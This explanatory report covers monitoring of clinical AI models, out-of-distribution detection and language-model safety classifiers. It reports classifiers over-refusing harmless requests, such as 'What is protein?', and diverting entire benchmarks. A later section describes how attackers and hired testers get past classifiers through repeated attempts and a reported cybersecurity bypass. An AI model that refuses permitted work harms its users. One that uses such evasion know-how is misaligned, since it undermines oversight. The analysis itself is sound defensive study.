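Faust and colleagues list 14 errors from 2019 to 2023, and all except the troponin fault were technical, such as a server restart, an expired certificate or a database that was unavailable during its nightly update. They chose the errors for convenience, so the list does not reliably show how common each type is. But it suggests that counting daily predictions is worthwhile, since a count of zero reveals a broken connection at once.

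The team also decided in advance what to tell the palliative care staff. A yellow message means that the tool may perform worse, for example because the scores are a day old, and that staff should use their own judgment. A red message means that they should not use the tool, for example because an input is missing.

The team had no agreed limit for drift. One member might ignore a 5% shift in an input while another wanted to act at once, so they discussed each shift by email. Faust and colleagues considered fixed limits, but these might have to differ for every input, which is impractical with 126 of them. Laboratories can start from the allowable total error, although they often disagree about its value. Control Tower's ranking of inputs by influence is only a partial substitute, because it shows which shifts are likely to matter but not how large a shift must be to change a patient's care.

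### Outcomes that come late or never

A hospital could avoid setting a limit for each input by measuring how often the model is right. For Control Tower, this would have required a separate data pipeline to record which patients received palliative care. The team left the pipeline out when the platform fell behind schedule and monitored the predicted probabilities instead. Those probabilities can shift because the patients have changed, and they can stay the same while the model becomes less accurate.

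Even with a pipeline, outcomes may arrive too late. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* includes a simulation of a model that warns of low blood pressure within 15 minutes. The relation between the model's inputs and patients' blood pressure changed at the 30th patient, and the alarm came five patients later. A fault in a cancer model would take much longer to detect. If a clinic assesses five patients a week and has to wait six months to learn whether a patient benefited, it will have assessed about 130 more patients before it learns the first outcome that could reveal a fault. The article suggests monitoring an earlier outcome as a warning sign, such as 5-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival.

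An earlier outcome does not help if acting on the prediction changes the outcome. Suppose the blood pressure model gives 100 warnings, and 60 of these patients would have had an episode without treatment. Its actual positive predictive value (PPV) is 60%. If staff respond to every warning and prevent 45 of the episodes, only 15 remain, and the PPV appears to be 15%. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* points out that the more effective a model is, the faster it will seem to get worse. For a model like mSTOP, the outcome may never be observed, because if a doctor stops treatment based on the prediction, nobody learns whether the patient would have responded.

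The most reliable solution is to hide the predictions for a random group of patients and see what happens to them. If the hospital hid 10 of the 100 warnings and 6 of those patients had an episode, the true PPV could still be between 26% and 88%. Hiding 100 warnings would narrow the range to about 50–70%, but about 45 patients would have an episode that a warning could have prevented. The other approach is to estimate statistically what would have happened without the warnings, which depends on strong assumptions that must hold the whole time. The article concludes that neither approach is definitive.

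These difficulties strengthen the case for monitoring inputs, which the hospital has before the model makes a prediction. They also mean that when an input alarm goes off, the hospital often cannot check whether the model's accuracy has suffered.

### Monitoring as hypothesis testing

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, object that hospitals mostly check models by hand, irregularly and without knowing how often the checks are wrong. They propose treating each check as a hypothesis test with error rates the hospital sets in advance.

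Their plan has two main stages. The first tests whether the data have changed. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that the reference and current data come from the same distribution, P_ref = P_cur. If the test rejects this, the second stage tests whether the model's performance M has fallen by more than a tolerance τ. Its null hypothesis is:

M_ref − M_cur ≤ τ

If performance has fallen too far, the hospital looks for the groups of patients most affected, collects confirmed outcomes for them and recalibrates the model.

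For the first stage, the hospital can use almost any measure of distance between two sets of data, including data with many variables. A permutation test turns the distance into a decision:

1. Calculate the distance between the reference data and the current data.
2. Pool the two sets, shuffle them and divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Calculate the distance between these groups, and repeat the shuffle about 1,000 times.
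4. Find the share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.
5. Signal a change if the p-value is below the chosen false alarm rate, such as 5%.

Suppose the reference NSE results are 10, 11, 12 and 13, and the current ones are 14, 15, 16 and 17. If the distance is the difference between the averages, it is 4. There are 70 ways to divide eight results into two groups of four, and only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give a difference of 4 or more. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or 2.9%, and the test signals a change. The test does not require normally distributed results, so it suits skewed data such as the radiology similarities better than 3 SD limits do.

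Control Tower's software marks an input red if its p-value is below 5%. That threshold applies to each test separately, so false alarms add up as they do for control samples. With 126 inputs, about six would be red by chance even if nothing had changed. If a hospital instead ran a new 5% test on every input twice a week, it could expect about 655 false alarms a year.

Dolin and colleagues deal with this problem only briefly. They recommend methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of signals that are false, which is roughly 1 minus the PPV. The Philadelphia clinicians would accept a rate of 80%. A simpler approach is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which gives 0.04% for each of 126 inputs. A thousand shuffles are too few to test at that level, because the real distance exceeds all 1,000 shuffled ones by chance about 0.1% of the time. The hospital would need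 more than 2,500 shuffles.

The guarantee also requires the records to be independent within each period. Control Tower scores the same patients repeatedly, and a shuffle that treats these scores as coming from separate patients will give too many false alarms. The hospital could use one score per patient, but patients who arrive together during an outbreak would still resemble each other. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and leave dependence over time to future work.

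A more basic problem is that the first null hypothesis is almost never exactly true, because a hospital's patients are always changing a little. Control Tower produces about 1.1 million scores in two weeks. Even if all of them were independent, a standard test against an equally large reference set would signal when the share of scores below some value had changed by just 0.2 percentage points. The detection would be correct, but a change that small probably makes no difference to anyone's care.

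The second test avoids this by allowing for some loss of accuracy, but it needs confirmed outcomes. If a model was 90% accurate, the hospital tolerates a fall to 85%, and accuracy has fallen to 80%, the hospital needs about 340 patients with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting that accuracy is below 85%, with a 5% false alarm rate. The clinic with five patients a week would take about 16 months to see that many, and would then have to wait for the last outcomes.

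Dolin and colleagues class control charts as heuristics rather than formal tests, but this distinction is too sharp for continuous monitoring. The settings of a cumulative sum chart already account for repeated checks, while a permutation test run twice a week needs a separate correction for them. Most usefully, they call for hospitals to state the false alarm rate and the tolerable loss of performance before monitoring starts, which hospitals can also do when they use a control chart.

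### Monitoring in practice and in regulation

Few makers of medical AI appear to plan for monitoring. Dolin and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI-based tools included a plan for surveillance after deployment. The share with a plan to monitor inputs could be lower, since some plans may cover only complaints or accuracy. But a hospital may monitor a tool whose maker has published no plan. Raymond believes most health systems have nothing resembling a quality control program for clinical AI, but gives no figures.

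Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, writes that Britain, the European Union and the United States all moved more of their oversight of medical AI to real-world use after approval during 2026, and warns that monitoring duties will help only if someone enforces and funds them. In 2022, European rules already required makers of medical devices to monitor them after sale, according to *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*. Such a duty can still leave individual inputs unchecked, because a maker can track complaints and average accuracy without looking at any patient's data before the model uses them.

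In the United States, much of this is still at the planning stage. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which asks for comments on topics including monitoring after sale but does not require any monitoring. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that the agency has authorized more than 1,600 AI devices without a central way to track how they perform in use, and has now commissioned a monitoring system.

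Who should do the monitoring is also in dispute. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* warns that a company monitoring its own product has a conflict of interest, although it can compare data from many hospitals. A hospital can choose the measures that matter to its patients but has only its own data. The article predicts that the two will share the work and recommends that an independent body carry out the monitoring that regulators rely on.

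When a hospital builds its own model, as Mayo did with Control Tower, there is no outside maker to share the work. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, for a separate law covering models that academic medical centers develop and use. Gottlieb argues that these models should be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices.

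## Out-of-distribution detection and input screening for language models

Control Tower's staff look at charts twice a week, too rarely to stop a single bad input before the model acts on it. To stop one in time, software has to score each input when it arrives, as the FDA group did with image similarity. Researchers have proposed many other out-of-distribution (OOD) scores, most of which use the model's confidence, a distance from the training data, or a likelihood.

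### Confidence, distance and likelihood

An image classifier calculates a number z_k for each class k it knows and converts these numbers into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The simplest OOD score is 1 minus the highest class probability, so an input counts as unusual when the model is unsure of its class. If a classifier for cats and dogs outputs logits of 4 for cat and 0 for dog, the probability of cat is 98% and the score is 0.02. A picture of an airplane can also score this low, because the two probabilities always add up to 1 whatever the picture shows.

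Distance scores use the feature vector from which the network computes its answer, not the answer itself. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance from the new image's features to the average features of the nearest class.

A likelihood score comes from a second model, trained to estimate how common each combination of features is in the training data. One such model is a normalizing flow, a chain of reversible steps f that turns the training features into a standard normal distribution. The density of an input x is then:

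log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|

Here p_Z is the standard normal density, and the last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the data. Suppose a single feature has a mean of 50 and an SD of 10. The step f(x) = (x − 50)/10 is enough, and the correction divides the density by 10. A value of 80 becomes 3, and its density is 90 times lower than the density at 50. Real flows use neural networks to choose the shifts and scales, so they can fit much more complicated patterns.

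### A comparison with ten other detectors

*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows* (Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues, 2025) fitted a normalizing flow to the features of existing image classifiers and compared it with ten other methods. None of the methods required retraining the classifier, which matters to hospitals because regulators may have approved a specific version.

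The researchers reported FPR95, the share of in-distribution images a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD images. They also reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is 50% for a detector that guesses.

In the first test, the expected images were small horizontal CT slices of the abdomen, and the OOD images included vertical slices, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. In the second, the expected images were MRI scans of adults with brain tumors. The table shows the flow and three of the other methods.

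| Method | Score | AUC, CT slices | FPR95, CT slices | AUC, brain scans | FPR95, brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Confidence | 85.5% | 100% | 46.6% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | Distance | 64.7% | 80.4% | 80.9% | 76.1% |
| ViM | Confidence and distance | 88.1% | 45.0% | 80.7% | 76.8% |
| Normalizing flow | Likelihood | 93.8% | 36.3% | 84.6% | 67.7% |

The flow performed best in both tests, but its false alarm rates are far too high for routine use. If 0.5% of images were anomalous, as in the FDA group's simulated CT stream before the change, a batch of 10,000 would contain 50 anomalous images. With an FPR95 of 36.3%, the flow would catch about 48 of them and wrongly flag about 3,600 normal images, for a positive predictive value (PPV) of 1.3%. In the test, three-quarters of the images were OOD, so the PPV at the same threshold was about 89%.

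The confidence score's FPR95 of 100% in the CT test probably means that more than 5% of the OOD images received the highest possible confidence, so only a threshold that flags every image can catch 95% of them. On the brain scans, eight of the ten existing methods had an AUC of about 50% or less, no better than guessing. The brain classifier was trained on only 274 scans, so its confidence may have carried little information.

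The average also hides large differences between kinds of anomaly. The next table shows the flow's results on the brain scans.

| OOD images | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Abdomen or lower spine | 0% |
| Scans with motion, ghosting or added noise | 0% |
| CT instead of MRI | 4% |
| Children with brain tumors | 72% |
| Adults who had had a stroke | 83% |
| Patients in sub-Saharan Africa | 85% |
| Scans reduced to a lower resolution | 90% |

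A hospital could use this detector to stop a scan of the wrong body part, much as a laboratory's feasibility limits stop impossible results, but it could hardly rely on it to notice an unfamiliar disease or group of patients. Someone also has to decide what counts as OOD. The classifier had never received scans from a hospital in Bern, but Lotfi and colleagues decided these were not OOD because they showed the same disease in the same kind of scan.

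The threshold for 95% sensitivity depends on the anomalies used to set it, so a hospital that doesn't know which anomalies will occur cannot determine that threshold. It can only choose what share of sound images to flag and accept the resulting sensitivity.

### Unusual is not the same as wrong

Even a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would flag a scan from a new machine that the model reads correctly. It would also pass the knee patient's hemoglobin result, because the value is ordinary even though it is recorded under the wrong name.

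*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that the usual scores do not measure whether an input is OOD. Confidence measures how sure the model is about which of its classes applies. Many pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, show several objects, so a model trained on it is rightly unsure about them even though they come from the same source as its training data. When the researchers used the model's uncertainty to separate such pictures from OOD images, the AUC was only about 0.6.

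Detectors also commonly make the opposite error of missing anomalies. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, confidence-type scores let through more than 60% of OOD images on average when the threshold accepted 95% of ordinary ones. Li and colleagues also call this figure FPR@95, but here it is the share of anomalies missed at a 5% false alarm rate, the reverse of the measure in the medical study. Average sensitivity was therefore below 40%, and at an anomaly rate of 0.5%, the PPV would be below 4%.

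Distance scores depend on the features that the classifier learned. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart and then gave it pictures of dogs. The training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the expected images with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

Likelihood seems to answer the right question, but it leaves out half of the comparison. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is OOD are:

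odds of OOD = (p(x | OOD) / p(x | in-distribution)) × prior odds

A likelihood model estimates only the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an input under the expected distribution. Li and colleagues give an example in which expected values have a mean of 0, OOD values have a mean of 2, and both have an SD of 1. The values 2 and −2 are equally likely under the expected distribution, so they get the same likelihood score. But 2 is 7.4 times as likely to come from the OOD source as from the expected one, while −2 is about 400 times as likely to come from the expected one. A detector cannot distinguish the two cases without information about where OOD values lie.

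The researchers saw this problem in practice. When they deliberately made a likelihood model of ImageNet features fit the training data worse, it detected OOD images better. The normalizing flow's good results therefore apply to the images in that study, and a better-fitting flow could do worse on others.

One way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to train the model with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. Another way is to train the model to give low-confidence predictions on a broad set of outside images. This improved detection on most of the researchers' tests but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed.

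That loss points to a conflict between tolerating noise and detecting it. A hospital usually wants its model to read a slightly noisy scan correctly, so developers train the model to ignore noise. The better they succeed, the less the noise changes the features that a detector uses. Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a system should cope with a change or report it. A laboratory faces the same decision when it can either correct a result for mild hemolysis or reject the sample.

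### Faults in the tests

Later work supports part of this criticism and traces other failures to the tests themselves. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark had put a class from the model's training data into its "OOD" set. When a detector correctly treated those images as familiar, the benchmark counted it as an error, so the AUC was 0.326, far worse than guessing. Removing the class raised the AUC to 0.911. This kind of fault is easy to repair, unlike the problem Li and colleagues describe, and the paper presents the two findings as complementary.

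*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared detectors across seventeen kinds of images and found that the best method for one kind was often a poor choice for another. The Mahalanobis distance had the lowest average error but scored 96 (lower is better) in its worst case. One image that a traditional benchmark labeled as far from ImageNet was a re-encoded copy of an ImageNet picture.

Tuning can also make detectors appear to improve when they have not. Developers often tune a detector on some images from an OOD dataset and test it on others from the same dataset. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) instead tested detectors on whole datasets excluded from tuning. As the detectors became more elaborate, their scores rose on the usual test but not on the unseen datasets, so they had learned to recognize particular collections of images.

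Given these results, a detector's published rank is a weak reason to choose it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* also notes that few researchers have verified OOD detection in safety-critical fields.

### What is unusual for a language model?

"Out of distribution" is harder to define for a large language model. Anthropic describes the training data of its model Claude Fable 5.1 as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Further training then turned the model into an assistant. Customers don't have this data, so they can't compare an input with it. Even if they did, they would have to choose between the broad initial data and the narrower examples of how an assistant should respond.

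The training data are also so varied that an input with an obvious mistake may closely resemble them. For example, a letter with the wrong patient's name looks like millions of other letters. Conversely, valid inputs can be unfamiliar, because people use these models for new questions and recent events. The training data of Fable 5.1 end in June 2026, so a report on any later event is new to the model, but that does not make it suspect.

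A language model can calculate the likelihood of a text directly, because it assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of one) given the tokens before it. The average surprise of a text with n tokens is:

surprise = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

A score based on surprise flags a harmless list of genuine part numbers, because nobody could guess the next digit, but passes a dangerous text such as a fluent but forged business letter, whose wording is predictable.

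A narrower reference is more useful. A company that runs a chatbot for delivery questions can compare each message with those from previous months, just as a laboratory can set limits from its own patients' results. A request for medical advice would then be unusual for this service, even if such requests are common on the internet.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) argues for using OOD detection alongside safety classifiers, which developers train to recognize particular kinds of harmful content. These classifiers can fail on inputs unlike their training examples, and an OOD score might reveal those inputs. According to the paper, earlier work on OOD detection for language model safety dealt almost entirely with deliberate attacks.

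### A classifier on live traffic

The safety classifiers that companies run on live traffic check whether an input belongs to a prohibited category, not whether it is unusual. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, screen for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers write a "constitution" of rules about what is allowed and use a language model to generate training examples from it.

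*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that works in two stages. First, a probe computes a score at each token from a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already produces. An exponential moving average, which laboratories also use on patients' results, smooths the scores so that one odd word does not trigger a flag. If the smoothed score crosses a threshold, a separate small language model examines the exchange, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to refuse. The check starts with the user's message and continues while the model writes its answer.

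Most of the compute savings come from running the second stage rarely. If running the separate classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, an earlier two-stage version took about 0.43 units, because its first classifier used 0.33 and passed on about 10% of traffic. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, for a total of about 0.055 units. This is about an eighth of the earlier version's total, which matches the reported saving.

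The researchers ran the new system as a shadow deployment, scoring a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on it. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries, fewer than 1 in 100 of those the probe passed on. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the original. The table shows the number of weaknesses found in each successive version per thousand attempts by hired testers to get around it.

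| System | Computing cost, relative to the older system | Live queries refused | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two stages, without probe | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

Anthropic says refusals fell by 87% from the 0.38% published for the original system. The fall is only about a third when compared with the researchers' own measurement of the older system, which was 0.073%. The reduction in compute is the clearer improvement.

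Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The figure is therefore an upper limit on false refusals as a share of all traffic, and the PPV is unknown. Out of a million queries, the system would refuse 500. If 1 query in 100,000 was prohibited and the system caught all ten, the PPV would be 2%. If 1 in 10,000 was prohibited and the system caught all 100, it would be 20%.

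### The cost of a wide safety margin

Developers also choose the refusal rate. When Anthropic launched the more capable Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests. According to Anthropic, they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many queries, but if each had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, a session would need about 100 queries to have a 5% chance of at least one flag.

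An average is also a poor guide to how often a particular user's inputs will be flagged. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the filter shortly after launch. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when independent organizations tested the model, the share of prompts diverted varied by benchmark and reached 100% on one. Specificity depends on who sends the inputs, just as a delta check for creatinine gives far more false flags in a kidney unit.

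A flagged request to Fable 5 goes to a less capable model instead of being refused. This makes false flags less disruptive, so a wide margin is easier to justify, but they were still a burden. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company rewrote the rules with more detail about harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related diversions by about 85% in its tests. It says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and professional research content, but doesn't give the classifier's sensitivity before and after the change, so people outside the company can't tell how much protection was lost, if any.

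### When someone adapts to the check

Guan and colleagues list adversarial inputs, which someone designs to fool a model, as a kind of anomaly alongside noisy and incomplete inputs. A check with 95% sensitivity misses 5% of the anomalies in a test set. Swapped tubes are accidents, so the check is about as likely to catch the next one as the last. The measured error rate is less reliable for adversarial inputs because an attacker can look for inputs that the check misses.

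If each attempt had an independent 95% chance of being caught, the chance that at least one of k attempts would get through is:

1 − 0.95^k

An attacker's chance of getting at least one attempt past the check is 64% with 20 attempts and 92% with 50. Once an attempt succeeds, the attacker can reuse it, so the check's sensitivity to that attack falls close to zero. At a sensitivity of 99.9%, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts for a 64% chance, but a program can make those quickly unless the operator limits or bans the account.

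Developers therefore measure how much effort it takes to defeat the system. Cunningham and colleagues' testers spent about 1,700 hours on roughly 198,000 attempts against the final version and found one serious weakness. This is good evidence that the system is hard to defeat, but one success is too few to rank it against the others. Even if the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as 0.028 per thousand attempts, above the older system's measured 0.019. Experts outside the official test also defeated the version without the probe across a whole range of prohibited questions, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

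Such measurements also go out of date when attackers find new techniques. Within days of Fable 5's launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more ordinary coding by mistake. Anthropic considers full robustness to such techniques "probably impossible". The 99% figure applies only to this known technique and does not predict how well the classifier will block new ones.

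### Checking what an agent reads

An AI agent uses a language model to choose and take actions, such as sending a payment, based partly on documents, sensor readings and results from other software. A wrong input can therefore cause harm before anyone reads the output.

*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested a critic, a second program that checks an agent's calls to other software before they run. The critic looks for calls that use the wrong tool or contain values with no basis in what the agent was given. On a difficult set of unfamiliar tools, the agent completed only about 2% of tasks with or without such safeguards. Only 27% of the failed runs contained the kind of error the critic looks for. Most of the others failed because the agent could not use the tools properly. For example, it called tools that did not exist or sent text where a number was required.

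A critic of this kind checks whether the action fits the input. If an agent correctly copies an account number from a forged invoice, the number matches the input, so the critic would probably approve the payment. Stopping the payment requires checking the invoice itself.

A delta check could do this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's agent pays 10,000 invoices a year. Before each payment, ordinary software compares the supplier's bank account with the one on that supplier's last paid and confirmed invoice, and holds the payment if they differ. In this example, 100 invoices a year show a new account because the supplier has changed banks, and 5 because of fraud.

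| | Held | Paid at once |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent invoices with a new account | 5 | 0 |
| Sound invoices | 100 | 9,895 |

The PPV is 5 out of 105, or 4.8%, close to the best that a delta check on one analyte achieves for swapped tubes. But the check catches all five frauds, and two flags a week are few enough to investigate. Bank accounts suit the method because they hardly ever change for one supplier and always differ between suppliers. In laboratory terms, their index of individuality is close to zero. The invoice amount would be a poor choice because it may change every month for legitimate reasons, just as glucose changes after meals.

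The response has to use independent evidence. An employee should call the supplier on a telephone number already on file, because the number on a forged invoice may belong to the forger. This call serves the same purpose as the blood group test in Farrell's trial. The comparison should also run outside the language model, so that the agent cannot skip it after reading an explanation of the new account in the invoice.

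The rule has the delta check's usual weaknesses. It cannot check a new supplier's first invoice because there is no earlier one to compare it with, and if an employee confirms a fraudulent account by mistake, that account becomes the reference. A forger who learns of the rule may also pose as a new supplier, a problem laboratories do not face.
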